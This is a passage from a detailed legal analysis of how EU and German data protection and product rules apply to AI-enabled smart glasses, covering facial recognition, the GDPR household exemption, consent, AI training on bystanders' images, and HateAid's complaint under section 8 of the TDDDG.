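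Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, may go further. Its government is considering a ban on facial recognition in public spaces as part of stricter rules on smart glasses, according to OECD's *Norway Plans Stricter Regulation of AI-Enabled Smart Glasses to Protect Privacy* (2026). A ban that covered private individuals would close the gap shown by the train example.

### Recognising friends

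There is a good case for letting some people use facial recognition. A blind person who enters a room may not know who is there until somebody speaks. Bosworth says the most common request Meta gets from blind people is to be told which people they know are in the room, and that nobody is asking for a global database of faces. Veterans with brain injuries have told the company they struggle to remember who they are talking to. In an earlier interview, Semafor's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth on the generative AI craze*, he also mentioned people with prosopagnosia, who can't recognise faces.

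The demand doesn't come only from Meta, though the company has an obvious interest in presenting the feature this way. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind in the United States, told *The New York Times* that he would support offering the glasses at its conference. Mike Buckley runs Be My Eyes, which makes technology for blind people and works with Meta. He said the feature was "so important and powerful" for them.

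Bosworth describes a fairly modest version of facial recognition. The glasses would recognise only people the wearer had met in person with the glasses on, and the data would stay encrypted on the wearer's device. The man on the train could not have used it to identify the woman unless he had met her before.

One objection is that the feature would not be just for disabled people. Bosworth himself says "You'd use it. I'd use it", and talks about forgetting names at parties. Forgetting a name is a much weaker reason to scan a room full of faces than being unable to see who is there.

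In Bosworth's example, either the other person introduces himself or the wearer tells the glasses to remember him. The second way would let the wearer save someone's face without permission. If the glasses accepted old photos, a man whose former partner had moved away to escape him could save her face from one and get an alert if she passed him in a crowd. He already knows her name, so a rule against identifying strangers would not protect her.

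Even if a wearer only wants to find friends in a café who have agreed to be recognised, the software has to convert every face in view into a template and compare it with the friends' templates. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices describe a very similar case, in which a hotel uses facial recognition to spot important guests who have agreed to it. The board considers this unlawful unless all the other guests the system scans have agreed too.

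A maker can reduce this problem by deleting each unmatched template within a fraction of a second. The software in Meta's app instead kept the faces it could not match until some later step. It was unfinished, and Meta might have changed it before launch. But Bosworth's promise should be judged first by what happens to the faces of people who aren't on the list.

The household exemption might protect a blind wearer whose glasses did all of this on the phone, but it might equally protect the man looking for his former partner. A specific law could treat the two cases differently. The GDPR lets the EU or a member state allow the use of biometric data for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards. Legislators could therefore permit facial recognition for people with a relevant disability, while requiring each friend's consent and the immediate deletion of everyone else's face template.

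Blind wearers could also get some of the benefit without face scanning. If a friend agreed, the friend's phone could send their name to the wearer's phone over Bluetooth. This would miss friends who had no phone with them or had never set up the feature, and it could not identify which of two people was standing on the left. It might still be enough for someone who mainly wants to know who is in the room.

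## Who is responsible under data protection law

Under the GDPR, a bystander who wants a recording deleted has to ask the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use the personal data. With smart glasses, the controller can be the wearer, the company behind the AI assistant, or both together. In some cases, there is no controller. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gave its view on this in its statement of 13 October 2026.

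The statement has 36 paragraphs on eight pages and does not name any manufacturer (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*). It is preliminary and not binding, but the authorities that agreed on it also investigate complaints, so a company that ignores it will probably face the same arguments again, though a court could reject them.

### When the wearer is exempt

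According to the EDPB, the household exemption applies if the wearer shares a photo or video only with a relative or friend, or uses the glasses for personal translation in a private context. It does not apply if the wearer posts the recording on a public social media account, or uses the glasses for official, professional or political activities. The wearer is then a controller, sometimes jointly with a company, and must meet all the duties in the GDPR. Criminal law can apply in either case.

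The EDPB's accompanying press release describes the exemption a little differently. In the statement, the exemption depends on who receives the video. In the press release, it seems to depend on who appears in it, as one example is a wearer who "records a video of family members or friends". A man who secretly films a woman in the street and shows the video only to a friend is therefore exempt on a literal reading of the statement, but probably not on a literal reading of the press release. The statement carries more weight because it is the text the board adopted. However, the board also wants authorities to interpret the exemption narrowly and decide case by case, so he could not count on being exempt.

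### Lindqvist, Ryneš and Buivids

The EDPB cites three judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to support the narrow interpretation of the exemption for purely personal or household activities. The judgments concern the 1995 data protection directive, but the GDPR kept the exemption.

Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made web pages at home for people preparing for their confirmation. She wrote about 18 of her colleagues without asking them, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor, and the appeal court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice, which held in 2003 that the exemption for personal or household activities covers only a person's private or family life. Publishing data on the internet for an indefinite number of people falls outside it.

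František Ryneš, a homeowner in the Czech Republic, put a camera under his roof after unknown attackers had repeatedly broken his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. After another attack, the recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. In 2014, the Court held that the exemption did not apply because the camera covered part of a public space. This did not in itself make the filming unlawful, because the law could take account of his legitimate interest in protecting his family and property.

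Sergejs Buivids filmed officers in a Latvian police station while he was giving a statement, and posted the video on YouTube. In 2019, the Court held that the exemption did not cover him because anyone could watch the video, and that the officers being at work made no difference. The Court said the rules that protect journalism might cover him, even though he was not a journalist, if his only aim was to inform the public. It left the Latvian judges to decide whether they did.

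Under *Lindqvist* and *Buivids*, an influencer who posts videos of strangers cannot rely on the household exemption. *Ryneš* is harder to apply. If filming part of a footpath were enough to lose the exemption, almost every holiday video would fall outside it, and the EDPB does not go that far. A possible distinction is that Ryneš's camera recorded the same place continuously for months, whereas a tourist films for a few seconds. The "super sensing" glasses that Meta was working on would be much closer to Ryneš's camera, because they would record the wearer's whole day.

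Two authorities take a stricter view than the EDPB's examples suggest. Luxembourg's CNPD says the GDPR is likely to apply when a wearer films passers-by in public, whether or not the wearer publishes anything. The Hamburg authority compares a commuter using the glasses on a train to someone with a body camera, according to PPC Land. It considers that the exemption ends where others suffer a foreseeable disadvantage, for example from being recorded covertly.

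Under Hamburg's view, a man who secretly films a woman becomes a controller before he shows the video to anyone. This protects her better than the EDPB's example does, but the rule is harder for ordinary wearers to follow, because the same video of a street musician could be exempt or not depending on whether people nearby had a fair chance to notice the camera.

### The maker and the AI provider

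As with facial recognition, the company is not exempt from data protection law just because the wearer is. The exemption protects people's private lives, so it does not cover a company that runs servers for millions of customers.

A company is a controller only for the decisions it makes, alone or with others. If it sells glasses that save videos to the wearer's own phone, and it never receives any data, it probably isn't a controller for those videos. The EDPB's clearest example of a controller is an AI provider that analyses a picture with other people in it to answer the wearer's question. Such a provider typically decides what its system collects, where its servers are and how long it keeps the pictures.

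The EDPB says that these companies "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet their own duties, including the duty to inform bystanders. Otherwise, a maker could claim to have met that duty simply by requiring wearers, in its terms of use, to warn everyone around them. Nicolaus (2026) notes in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* that Meta's rules already forbid wearers to tape over the recording light. The rule is sensible, but bystanders are not party to it and cannot enforce it. Wearers also cannot redesign the light or decide what happens on Meta's servers.

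Only the wearer can speak to the people nearby, so the EDPB tells wearers to inform others explicitly. Manufacturers could raise this point in reply, but it does not mean that they have nothing left to do.

The Hamburg authority goes further and holds wearers jointly responsible for some of what Meta does. PPC Land reports that the authority considers the household exemption no longer applies if a wearer leaves AI training switched on, because the recordings then serve a company's purposes outside the wearer's private life. In that case, the wearer and Meta become joint controllers for the bystanders' data used in training.

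In *Fashion ID* (2019), one of the judgments the authority cites, a German online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they did not click it. The Court of Justice held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, a wearer could share responsibility for sending a picture to Meta, though not for every later use.

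Hamburg's theory helps bystanders, who can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, including the wearer. But it is hard on wearers, because Meta's training is on by default in the EU and many of them would have become joint controllers without doing anything. The EDPB's examples of wearers who become controllers all involve something the wearer does, such as posting publicly, and it would be risky to assume that a court would adopt Hamburg's theory.

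### The same scene in three versions

Suppose Marta uses her smart glasses to film a friend blowing out birthday candles on a café terrace. The glasses also film two strangers at the next table and record one of them talking about her divorce.

#### Marta sends the video to her friend

On the EDPB's interpretation, Marta is exempt from the GDPR, so nobody is a controller for her private use of the video. A company that carries or stores it still has its own duties. Marta needs no legal ground for filming the strangers, and the GDPR does not require her to inform them. The woman at the next table can ask Marta to delete the video but has no right under the GDPR to insist. If the Hamburg authority's stricter interpretation is correct and the woman had no fair chance to notice the filming, she has the same rights as if Marta had posted the video.

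National law may help her in either case. The CNPD explains that courts in Luxembourg distinguish between pictures that target a person and those of a general scene. A targeted picture requires consent, though posing for it may count as consent. For a general scene, informing people is usually enough. People can sue for damages or an injunction if a photographer breaches their image rights. The woman on the terrace is in the background, so she would have a weaker case than the women whom men in France and Britain filmed as the main subject.

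Luxembourg also makes it a crime to record someone's image or voice without consent in a place that is not open to the public. The penalty is eight days to a year in prison, a fine of €251 to €5,000, or both. The offence would cover recording in a changing room but not on an ordinary café terrace.

#### Marta posts the video publicly

Marta is now a controller. She needs a legal ground for showing the two strangers, and has to tell them who she is, what she is doing with the recording and what rights they have. She may publish only what she needs for her purpose, and must not keep the recording longer than necessary. The platform is a separate controller for its own uses of the post, such as showing it to other people or training AI on it.

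She should have informed the strangers when she filmed them, and by the time she decides to post the video they may have gone home. The simplest solution is to blur their faces and mute their conversation before posting, which would leave little personal data about them.

If Marta posts the video unchanged, the woman can demand a copy, object to the publication and ask Marta to delete it. Marta normally has a month to respond and may not charge a fee. The man in London who offered to remove a woman's video as a "paid service" would normally have to do so for free under the British version of the GDPR. The woman in Marta's video can also complain to a data protection authority or claim compensation in court.

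*Buivids* could change the outcome if the video showed a waiter insulting a customer and Marta posted it to inform the public. The three judgments don't settle what happens if she shares it with 800 followers on a private account, an audience larger than one friend but smaller than the general public.

#### Marta asks the AI assistant a question

Suppose Marta asks her smart glasses what the building behind her friend is. The camera takes a picture that includes strangers, and the app sends it to the AI provider. The provider is a controller because it analyses the picture. It needs a legal ground for using the strangers' data, has to inform them and may use only the data it needs to answer. For a question about a building, it could blur faces before the picture leaves the phone.

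Marta's own responsibility is less clear. The EDPB's example of exempt use is translation in a private context, but a busy terrace is hardly private. In the Hamburg authority's view, she is a controller if identifiable strangers are in the picture, and a joint controller with Meta if she has left AI training turned on.

The woman has the same basic rights against the provider as she had against Marta, but they are much harder to use because the provider doesn't know her name. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that cannot tell which data belongs to someone may refuse requests for access or deletion unless that person supplies enough information to find it. She could give the time and place, but she would probably also need Marta's account name. The provider could search for her face instead, but that would involve biometric data and intrude on her privacy more than what she is complaining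 about.

Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026) distinguishes devices that record from devices that only process sensor data to perform a function. Cars and vacuum robots also have cameras, but few people feel filmed when a robot steers around them. The distinction is useful because a picture that the provider deletes after two seconds does less harm than one it keeps for a year. The GDPR still applies to the assistant, however, because capturing and analysing personal data counts as processing even if nobody stores it.

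### Why consent rarely works

Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the EDPB's view that a maker or AI provider would find it difficult to get such consent from bystanders with whom it has no relationship. Consent is also invalid if it comes after the recording.

Poland's data protection authority, UODO, advises wearers to get consent before sharing recordings of other people. This is consistent with the EDPB's position if the consent covers only the sharing, because consent given after a recording cannot make an unlawful recording lawful.

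The Hamburg authority based its analysis of valid consent to a recording on a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice about body cameras in Swedish public transport, according to PPC Land. The Court held that people must receive the essential facts, such as who is filming and why, at the time of filming. The authority concluded that wearers would have to inform bystanders, for example by announcing the recording or wearing a visible sign. Bystanders would also need to know that their data might go to Meta AI and perhaps be used to train it.

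Meta could argue that the Swedish case is different because the transport company filmed passengers with its own staff's cameras, whereas Meta receives pictures from its customers. The GDPR has a separate rule for data that a controller gets from someone else, which excuses the controller from informing people if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. But it is hard for Meta to present itself as a mere recipient, because the assistant determines when a picture is needed and takes it, without the wearer choosing to send a finished photo as they would when uploading a holiday picture.

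Even a conscientious wearer would struggle to get everyone's consent. If a terrace had twelve other guests and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be about 28 per cent. Anyone who agreed could later withdraw consent, but would need to know how to reach the wearer or the company.

### Legitimate interests and AI training

Companies that cannot get consent usually rely on legitimate interests. To do so, a company must have a genuine and lawful interest, the use of the data must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

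Answering the wearer's question and training a model are separate uses, and each has to pass the test. When the Irish authority asked the EDPB (2024) for an opinion on AI models, it also asked separately about developing a model and using it. A wearer who wants to know what a sign says has an obvious interest in the answer, and a stranger standing next to the sign loses little if the company deletes the picture at once.

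Training is much harder to justify. Improving an AI assistant is a real interest, so Meta would probably pass the first part of the test. The second part is more doubtful, because Meta could pay for pictures taken with consent. The third is the hardest, because bystanders do not expect to help train an AI system by walking past somebody in glasses. SmarterArticles quotes the EDPB as saying that legitimate interests would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training, given how little bystanders know. The same goes for other commercial uses beyond the service the wearer asked for, though the EDPB does not rule them out altogether.

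In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest. The Hamburg authority considers that decision irrelevant to bystanders recorded by smart glasses, PPC Land reports. Unlike bystanders, Facebook users had signed up, could read Meta's announcements and object, and had made their posts public themselves.

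The authority has the better argument, though the difference between public posts and camera footage is smaller than the authority suggests. Public posts also contain pictures of people who never joined Facebook and did not choose to appear in them. But people select the photos they publish, whereas the assistant's camera captures whoever is in front of it.

The Hamburg authority sees a possible exception for blind and partially sighted wearers. Their interests in finding their way, recognising objects and taking part in social life can be legitimate and outweigh a bystander's in a particular case. People can also often tell that the wearer is blind from a cane, a guide dog or an armband. The exception matters in practice, since Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland in July 2026. It would help a blind wearer use the assistant, but it does little to justify training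 AI on the pictures afterwards.

### The signals the EDPB suggests

Much of the difficulty with consent and legitimate interests comes from bystanders' not knowing about the recording. The EDPB finds that current indicators leave many of them unaware, and that ordinary privacy notices are no help because the company has no way to reach them. SmarterArticles lists the alternatives it suggests:

- lights that people can see in many lighting conditions
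- sounds, such as a shutter click
- spoken commands that others can hear
- alerts on the phones of people who have opted in to them
- frames that look different from ordinary glasses

The EDPB wants these signals to be impossible or difficult to disable, and recording to be impossible while the indicator is covered. It adds in footnotes that people with poor sight may miss a light, and that anyone could mistake a white light for a reflection or sun glare.

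A click would warn blind bystanders and people behind the wearer better than a light would, but it is easy to miss in a noisy bar, and a single click at the start of a video would not warn someone who arrives a minute later. Spoken commands would only help if they were compulsory, but that would exclude wearers who cannot speak. Phone alerts would reach people who already worry about smart glasses and miss everyone who has never heard of them.

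Bystanders cannot learn from these signals who the controller is or whether their pictures will be used to train an AI system. The CNPD says that an indicator light alone does not satisfy the GDPR's rules on informing people. A scannable code on the frame would give bystanders more information, but few people would get close enough to a stranger to scan it.

The GDPR obliges controllers to build data protection into the way they use data, but a company that makes the hardware without being a controller has no such duty. The EDPB has called for common industry standards and can encourage such a company to add a louder click or a brighter light, but authorities would need other laws to force it to do so.

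### What national authorities tell wearers

Advice to wearers differs by country. UODO tells Poles to use smart glasses as carefully as a camera or phone, to avoid using them in places such as swimming pools and doctors' consulting rooms, and to delete recordings they no longer need. It also reminds them that they are legally responsible for unlawful recordings. The CNPD is more discouraging, warning that a private person who films on public roads could face "serious difficulties" in showing a valid legal ground.

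*Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) reports the Hamburg authority's conclusion that recording people outside the wearer's close circle is permissible only in rare cases of legitimate interest. Besides using the light, wearers would have to speak to people or display pictograms. Nicolaus fairly criticises the authority for not making clear from which distances and angles it tested the light, but this hardly affects the legal conclusion, because the authority considers that a light alone would not give people enough information.

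The Dutch authority (AP) is also stricter than the EDPB about buying smart glasses. The EDPB accepts that people will buy them and asks wearers to respect others' privacy and dignity. A wearer who follows that advice can still film a friend in the park and send her the video. The AP would rather people did not buy the glasses for now.

However, the AP cannot fine someone for ignoring its advice, because buying a pair of glasses does not breach the GDPR. Under Hamburg's interpretation, filming a stranger without a legal ground is itself a breach, and an authority could fine the wearer or order them to delete the video.

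### Who can enforce the law against Meta

Nicolaus says a man allegedly filmed a woman secretly at Munich's Oktoberfest. A woman in that position could complain to a German authority about both the man and Meta. The German authority could handle the complaint about the man, but the complaint about Meta's use of the footage would normally go to Ireland, because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin.

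For this reason, the Irish authority, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), leads on the cross-border activities of many large technology companies. It can demand information from a company, inspect its systems, order it to stop using data and fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Ireland's public health service €645,000 over its storage of paper records and ordered it to make changes.

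The DPC sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have about a month to object, according to the Law Society Gazette's *DPC’s draft decision on Meta probe*. If the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute. Its decision is binding, unlike its statement on smart glasses. The process can lead to large penalties, such as the €405 million fine the DPC imposed on Meta in 2022 over children's data on Instagram, which Meta appealed.

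Hamburg's data protection authority is responsible for Meta within Germany, but its September report does not oblige Meta to do anything. In an emergency, a national authority can act without the Irish regulator and impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. Hamburg did this in 2021, banning Facebook from using data from WhatsApp users in Germany, but the EDPB declined to extend the ban to the rest of Europe. When Norway took emergency action against Meta's personalised advertising in 2023, the EDPB did order wider action. An emergency measure on smart glasses is therefore possible, but the authority would have to show why it could not wait for the Irish regulator.

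A manufacturer without an office in the EU has no lead authority, so the Dutch, French and German authorities can each act against it. They may find it hard to collect a fine, as the Clearview case suggests.

#### What the Irish authority has done

By early December 2026, the DPC had not announced a formal inquiry into Meta's current smart glasses. It may be looking into them privately, since much of its work with companies is not public.

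When Facebook launched its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021, the DPC was already worried that people could use them to film others without their knowledge, according to ITPro's *Irish DPC threatens probe over Facebook’s Ray-Ban smart glasses*. The DPC and the Italian authority asked Facebook to demonstrate that the recording light worked and to run an information campaign.

The DPC has preferred to negotiate over AI training. It began talking to Meta in March 2024 and issued a statement on 21 May 2025, after Meta had added safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ireland*. Meta started training on Europeans' public posts six days later. The safeguards were designed mainly for users and protect bystanders much less.

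The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has since become firmer about protecting people who are not users. On 4 December 2026, it announced that several unnamed companies had promised not to train AI on private messages that AI agents can read. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) describes such training as a serious intrusion for "users and non-users" that does not comply with the GDPR. It notes that someone who writes to an AI agent's owner probably does not know that the agent can read the message.

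A bystander is in much the same position, although the announcement does not mention smart glasses. The comparison is strongest for pictures and conversations from inside a home. Meta could argue that people expect less privacy in a busy street than in a private message, but that would not show that they expect their data to be used to train AI. The announcement shows that the DPC can change companies' plans without a long inquiry or a fine. Because the DPC named neither the companies nor the exact terms, outsiders will struggle to check whether the companies keep their promises.

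### Rights for people who do not know

Critics object that these rights don't help people who never find out they were recorded. HateAid's co-founder Anna-Lena von Hodenberg told Soares that the first hurdle is "Do you know that you are filmed?" Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, adds that bystanders who do notice must still approach the wearer and ask them to delete the footage. Asking takes courage if the wearer is a man who has just been harassing them.

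The objection is largely correct for rights that a person has to exercise. The woman on the terrace cannot request a copy of a picture she doesn't know about, or object to its use. Some people find out when a video appears online, as several of the women in France and Britain did, and can then exercise their rights. If a picture goes only to an AI provider, the person in it will probably never find out that way. The data omnibus could also weaken the right to object to AI training.

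A controller's duties do not depend on a complaint, so Meta needs a legal ground for every stranger's picture it uses. An authority can investigate on its own initiative, as Hamburg's did when it took the glasses apart, and some countries let organisations bring cases without a request from a particular victim.

The activist and law student Theresia Crone told Soares that it is very difficult to prove that a company used someone's data to train AI. This is a serious obstacle for an individual, but in an investigation the GDPR requires the controller to show that it has complied. The Hamburg technicians could not read Meta's encrypted traffic, but the DPC can order Meta to disclose which pictures it keeps, for how long, and whether it trains AI on them. If the DPC found that Meta had no legal ground, it could order the company to stop using all pictures of bystanders, including people who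 still don't know they were filmed.

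## Whether the glasses may be sold: product rules and bans

The GDPR governs what people and companies do with personal data, not which cameras they may buy or own. Shops could therefore still sell smart glasses even if the Irish authority ordered Meta to stop using pictures of bystanders. Taking the glasses off the market requires a product law. Germany has one, but its authorities disagree about whether it covers smart glasses.

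### Rules on use and rules on products

A rule on use bans specific acts by wearers, such as filming in a changing room. It still allows harmless uses, but to enforce it, somebody has to notice the breach, find the wearer and prove what they did, usually after the video is online.

A product rule applies to makers, importers and shops before anyone has filmed anything. Authorities can supervise a few dozen companies much more easily than millions of wearers. But the rule also affects a wearer who only wants to film her own children.

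Many product rules set a condition for sale instead of banning the product outright, and most European campaigners who demand a "ban" want such a condition. HateAid wants sales to stop until makers build in stronger safeguards, according to MLex's *Ray-Ban Meta Smart Glasses target of criminal complaint in Germany* (2026). A German petition with nearly 200,000 signatures makes a similar demand, with exceptions for people who need the glasses as an aid (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, *Fast 200.000 Unterschriften gegen Spanner-Brillen*, 2026). The Dutch Consumentenbond objects to Meta's glasses in their current form. Meta could largely meet all three demands by redesigning the glasses.

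### The German ban on disguised recording devices

Section 8 of Germany's Telecommunications Digital Services Data Protection Act (TDDDG) bans making, importing, selling or possessing certain disguised recording devices, according to the unofficial translation in DATUREX's *§ 8 TDDDG Misuse of Telecommunications Installations*.

Because the ban includes possession, it could affect wearers as well as companies. If the Ray-Ban Metas fell under section 8, everyone in Germany who has a pair would possess a prohibited device, including blind people who use the glasses to read letters. The section exempts people who find or inherit such a device and promptly hand it over, and ministries can allow other exceptions in the public interest, but it does not mention disability.

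The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which enforces the ban, has acted before against products already in people's homes. In early 2017, under an older version of the law, it asked parents to destroy an interactive doll called Cayla, according to *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?* by CMS. It later banned the sale and possession of children's smartwatches that it considered spy devices.

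#### Sending the recording elsewhere

Section 8 covers "telecommunications installations", meaning equipment that transmits. The Bundesnetzagentur (2024) tells consumers that a smart everyday product is illegal if it can record sounds or images without people noticing and can also send them to other devices over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

Smart glasses clearly meet the transmission requirement because they send photos and videos to the wearer's phone. A hidden camera that only saves its pictures on a memory card would not meet it.

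#### Looking like something else

The device must also imitate another object or be disguised as an everyday one. HateAid says this describes the Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer because it is almost indistinguishable from the ordinary Wayfarer.

A device can apparently be illegal even if it works as the everyday object it looks like. Cayla was a real doll, and robot vacuum cleaners do clean floors, but the agency still considers a robot vacuum cleaner illegal if it can secretly send pictures to its owner's phone. So a manufacturer probably couldn't defend smart glasses by arguing that they are real glasses, with lenses that some owners need to see properly.

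It is more useful to ask whether people expect a camera in the object. They expect one in a phone, so nobody would call an ordinary phone a disguised camera. If smart glasses became as familiar as phones, it would be harder to argue that they are disguised. The ban could then weaken just as the covert filming that worries BEUC became more common.

#### Being intended for secret recording

Section 8 applies only if the device is "particularly suitable for and intended for" secretly recording a person's image or private speech. The law treats a device as intended for secret recording if the people affected can't clearly recognise the recording function during the device's intended use. Section 8 could therefore apply even though Meta sells the glasses for holiday videos, music and phone calls. Most of the legal dispute is about the recording light.

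The words "during the intended use" help manufacturers when someone covers the light with a sticker, because that is not an intended use, and Meta forbids its customers to tape over it. The Dutch finding that five of six pairs kept recording with a covered light is therefore weak evidence of a breach. It matters more that people often miss an uncovered light, which the Hamburg data protection authority found practically invisible outdoors.

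The best evidence for a breach concerns the AI assistant. The Hamburg authority found that the light on the second-generation Ray-Ban Metas does not come on when the wearer talks to the assistant about the surroundings. Looking at a plant and asking what it is must count as an intended use, and HateAid's complaint is about a second-generation model. Meta could fix this with a software update.

### The complaint and the agency's answer

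HateAid filed its criminal complaint on 12 August 2026 with a Frankfurt prosecutors' office that specialises in internet crime. HateAid accuses the management of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban and Oakley, and of four retailers: the opticians Fielmann, Apollo-Optik and Mister Spex, and the electronics chain MediaMarkt. Apollo-Optik belongs to EssilorLuxottica, which also owns Ray-Ban and Oakley.

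HateAid argues that selling the glasses is itself a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. It wants a landmark ruling on the product rather than the punishment of individual men who film women. Prosecutors have begun a preliminary review, according to Slashdot's *German Advocacy Group Lodges Criminal Complaint Over Meta AI Glasses*, which quotes Reuters. HateAid itself points out that the presumption of innocence applies.

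The Federal Network Agency disagrees with HateAid. A spokesperson said the agency currently interprets the law as allowing people to own, import and sell smart glasses if the recording function is clearly recognisable, for example through a light. Köver (2026), in *Kann man Überwachungsbrillen verbieten?*, adds that the agency monitors the market and decides on bans case by case. In August, it had no formal proceedings under way against Meta or any other maker.

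Both sides think that bystanders must be able to tell when someone is recording them, so they are closer on the law than they seem. They disagree about whether a small white light is enough, which is a factual question that can be tested.

The agency's position has some merit. In December 2023, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023) told consumers that smart glasses were illegal unless a light or sound alerted people "sufficiently", and gave similar advice the following year. A manufacturer that fitted a light could reasonably believe it had done what the agency wanted.

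But a light that few people notice is not a sufficient warning. The evidence from Hamburg, the Netherlands and HateAid's survey counts against the agency's position on this point. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, considers a ban possible (UC Today, *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*). In September, members of the federal parliament also criticised the agency for refusing to act (Nicolaus, 2026, *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche*).

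HateAid therefore has the better argument about the light, but it may not get a conviction. German criminal law excuses people who could not have avoided mistakenly believing that they were acting legally. A shop manager who relied on public statements from the responsible agency would have a good claim to this defence. Prosecutors could also drop the case without deciding whether the glasses are legal.

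A more direct way for the agency to find out what section 8 means would be to open proceedings against a single model. If it then banned the model, the manufacturer could challenge the ban in an administrative court without anyone having to risk prison.

### What the Bundesrat asked for

On 20 November, the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments in federal lawmaking, proposed changing the test when it commented on a government bill against digital violence. The bill consists largely of rules on use and would make secret voyeuristic recordings, sexualised deepfakes and digital stalking criminal offences. The Bundesrat supports this but also wants a stricter product rule.

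The Bundesrat asked for the TDDDG to cover devices that are "technically capable" of recording unnoticed. According to Köver (2026), *Bundesrat will strengere Regeln für Smart Glasses*, this would probably ban many popular models in Germany. At present, a clearly visible light can keep smart glasses legal. Under the Bundesrat's wording, a light that the wearer can defeat with a sticker might not be enough, and the Dutch tests would become much more important.

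The wording would also cover phones, which the Bundesrat presumably doesn't want to ban, because a phone in a shirt pocket can film with its screen dark and is therefore technically capable of recording unnoticed. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the requirement that the device be disguised. They could also specify what legal smart glasses must do, such as stop the camera whenever something blocks the recording light. Manufacturers would then know what to build, and one of the six pairs in the Dutch tests already did this.

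#### The exception for assistive use

The Bundesrat wants to keep the "legitimate use" of smart glasses as assistive technology legal. This would fill a gap in section 8, but it leaves the practical details open.

A shop could ask customers for proof of a disability, as health insurers do for some aids. That would control sales reasonably well, but not how the glasses are used if the customer lends them to someone else. Alternatively, manufacturers could sell a version that describes the surroundings but can't save or post videos.

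Either solution depends on somebody still selling the glasses in Germany. Ray-Ban Metas are probably affordable for blind people partly because so many sighted people buy them. If the general public could no longer buy them, Meta might not make a German version for a much smaller group. An exception for blind people could therefore still leave them without the glasses.

#### Where the proposal stands

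The Bundesrat's opinion is only a request, and the Bundestag, Germany's elected parliament, will decide whether to adopt it. Members of the Bundestag seem to want stricter rules without a ban. On 12 November, the Bundestag's *Abgeordnete sehen Regelungsbedarf bei Smart Glasses* (2026) reported that the parliamentary groups saw a need for action but had no concrete initiative yet to change the TDDDG. Later that month, members of the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens said they wanted to make secret filming harder but rejected a ban (*Rufe nach strengeren Regeln für Smart Glasses*, 2026).

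The Social Democrat Carolin Wagner, one of three politicians who accepted the petition outside the Reichstag on 11 November, said that if section 8 doesn't work against smart glasses, there is a problem with enforcement. She also wants to tighten the law because people in practice don't notice the recording, even though the light means that the camera is not completely disguised. The agency could act immediately if the problem is enforcement, but the Bundestag would have to close any gap in the law.

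On the day the Bundesrat met, Bitkom repeated its opposition to a blanket ban in a press release titled *Träger von Smart Glasses nicht unter Generalverdacht stellen* (2026), or "Don't treat all smart glasses wearers as suspects". This is a fair objection to a ban on all smart glasses, but a much weaker one to a rule about lights, which would bother only wearers who want to film unnoticed.

Germany may also have to notify the European Commission of its draft rule. EU countries generally have to do this for technical rules on products and then wait at least three months, so that others can object to new trade barriers. If Germany failed to notify the Commission or to wait, manufacturers could ask a court not to apply the rule. The Bundesrat also wants the German government to push for minimum technical requirements throughout the EU, including safeguards that wearers can't switch off, cover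 or tamper with.

### What EU product rules require

Several EU rules already affect the design of smart glasses. They do a good deal to protect the wearer from hackers, but they give bystanders little protection against the wearer.

#### The Radio Equipment Directive

The Radio Equipment Directive covers products that communicate by radio, including over Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Since 1 August 2025, most new internet-connected devices have had to meet additional security requirements. They must not harm networks or misuse network resources, they must have safeguards for personal data and privacy, and those that handle payments must offer some protection against fraud. The rules expressly cover wearable devices.

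In practice, a manufacturer has to prevent strangers from connecting to the glasses, protect the data the glasses store and send, and provide secure updates. If it follows the official technical standards, it can usually check its own product and add the CE mark itself, so the mark on smart glasses is often the manufacturer's own declaration rather than the result of an official test.

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that someone nearby could take control of several pairs of smart glasses without the wearer's login details. Any maker that put those pairs on the market after 1 August 2025 probably breached the directive.

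But the directive requires safeguards for the privacy "of the user and of the subscriber", which for smart glasses means the wearer or whoever pays for the connection, not bystanders. It would be difficult to use this wording to require a brighter recording light, even though the light is also part of the hardware. If EU legislators want the safeguards to cover bystanders, they will probably have to change the directive itself.

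#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act extends security requirements to nearly all products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties apply in stages.

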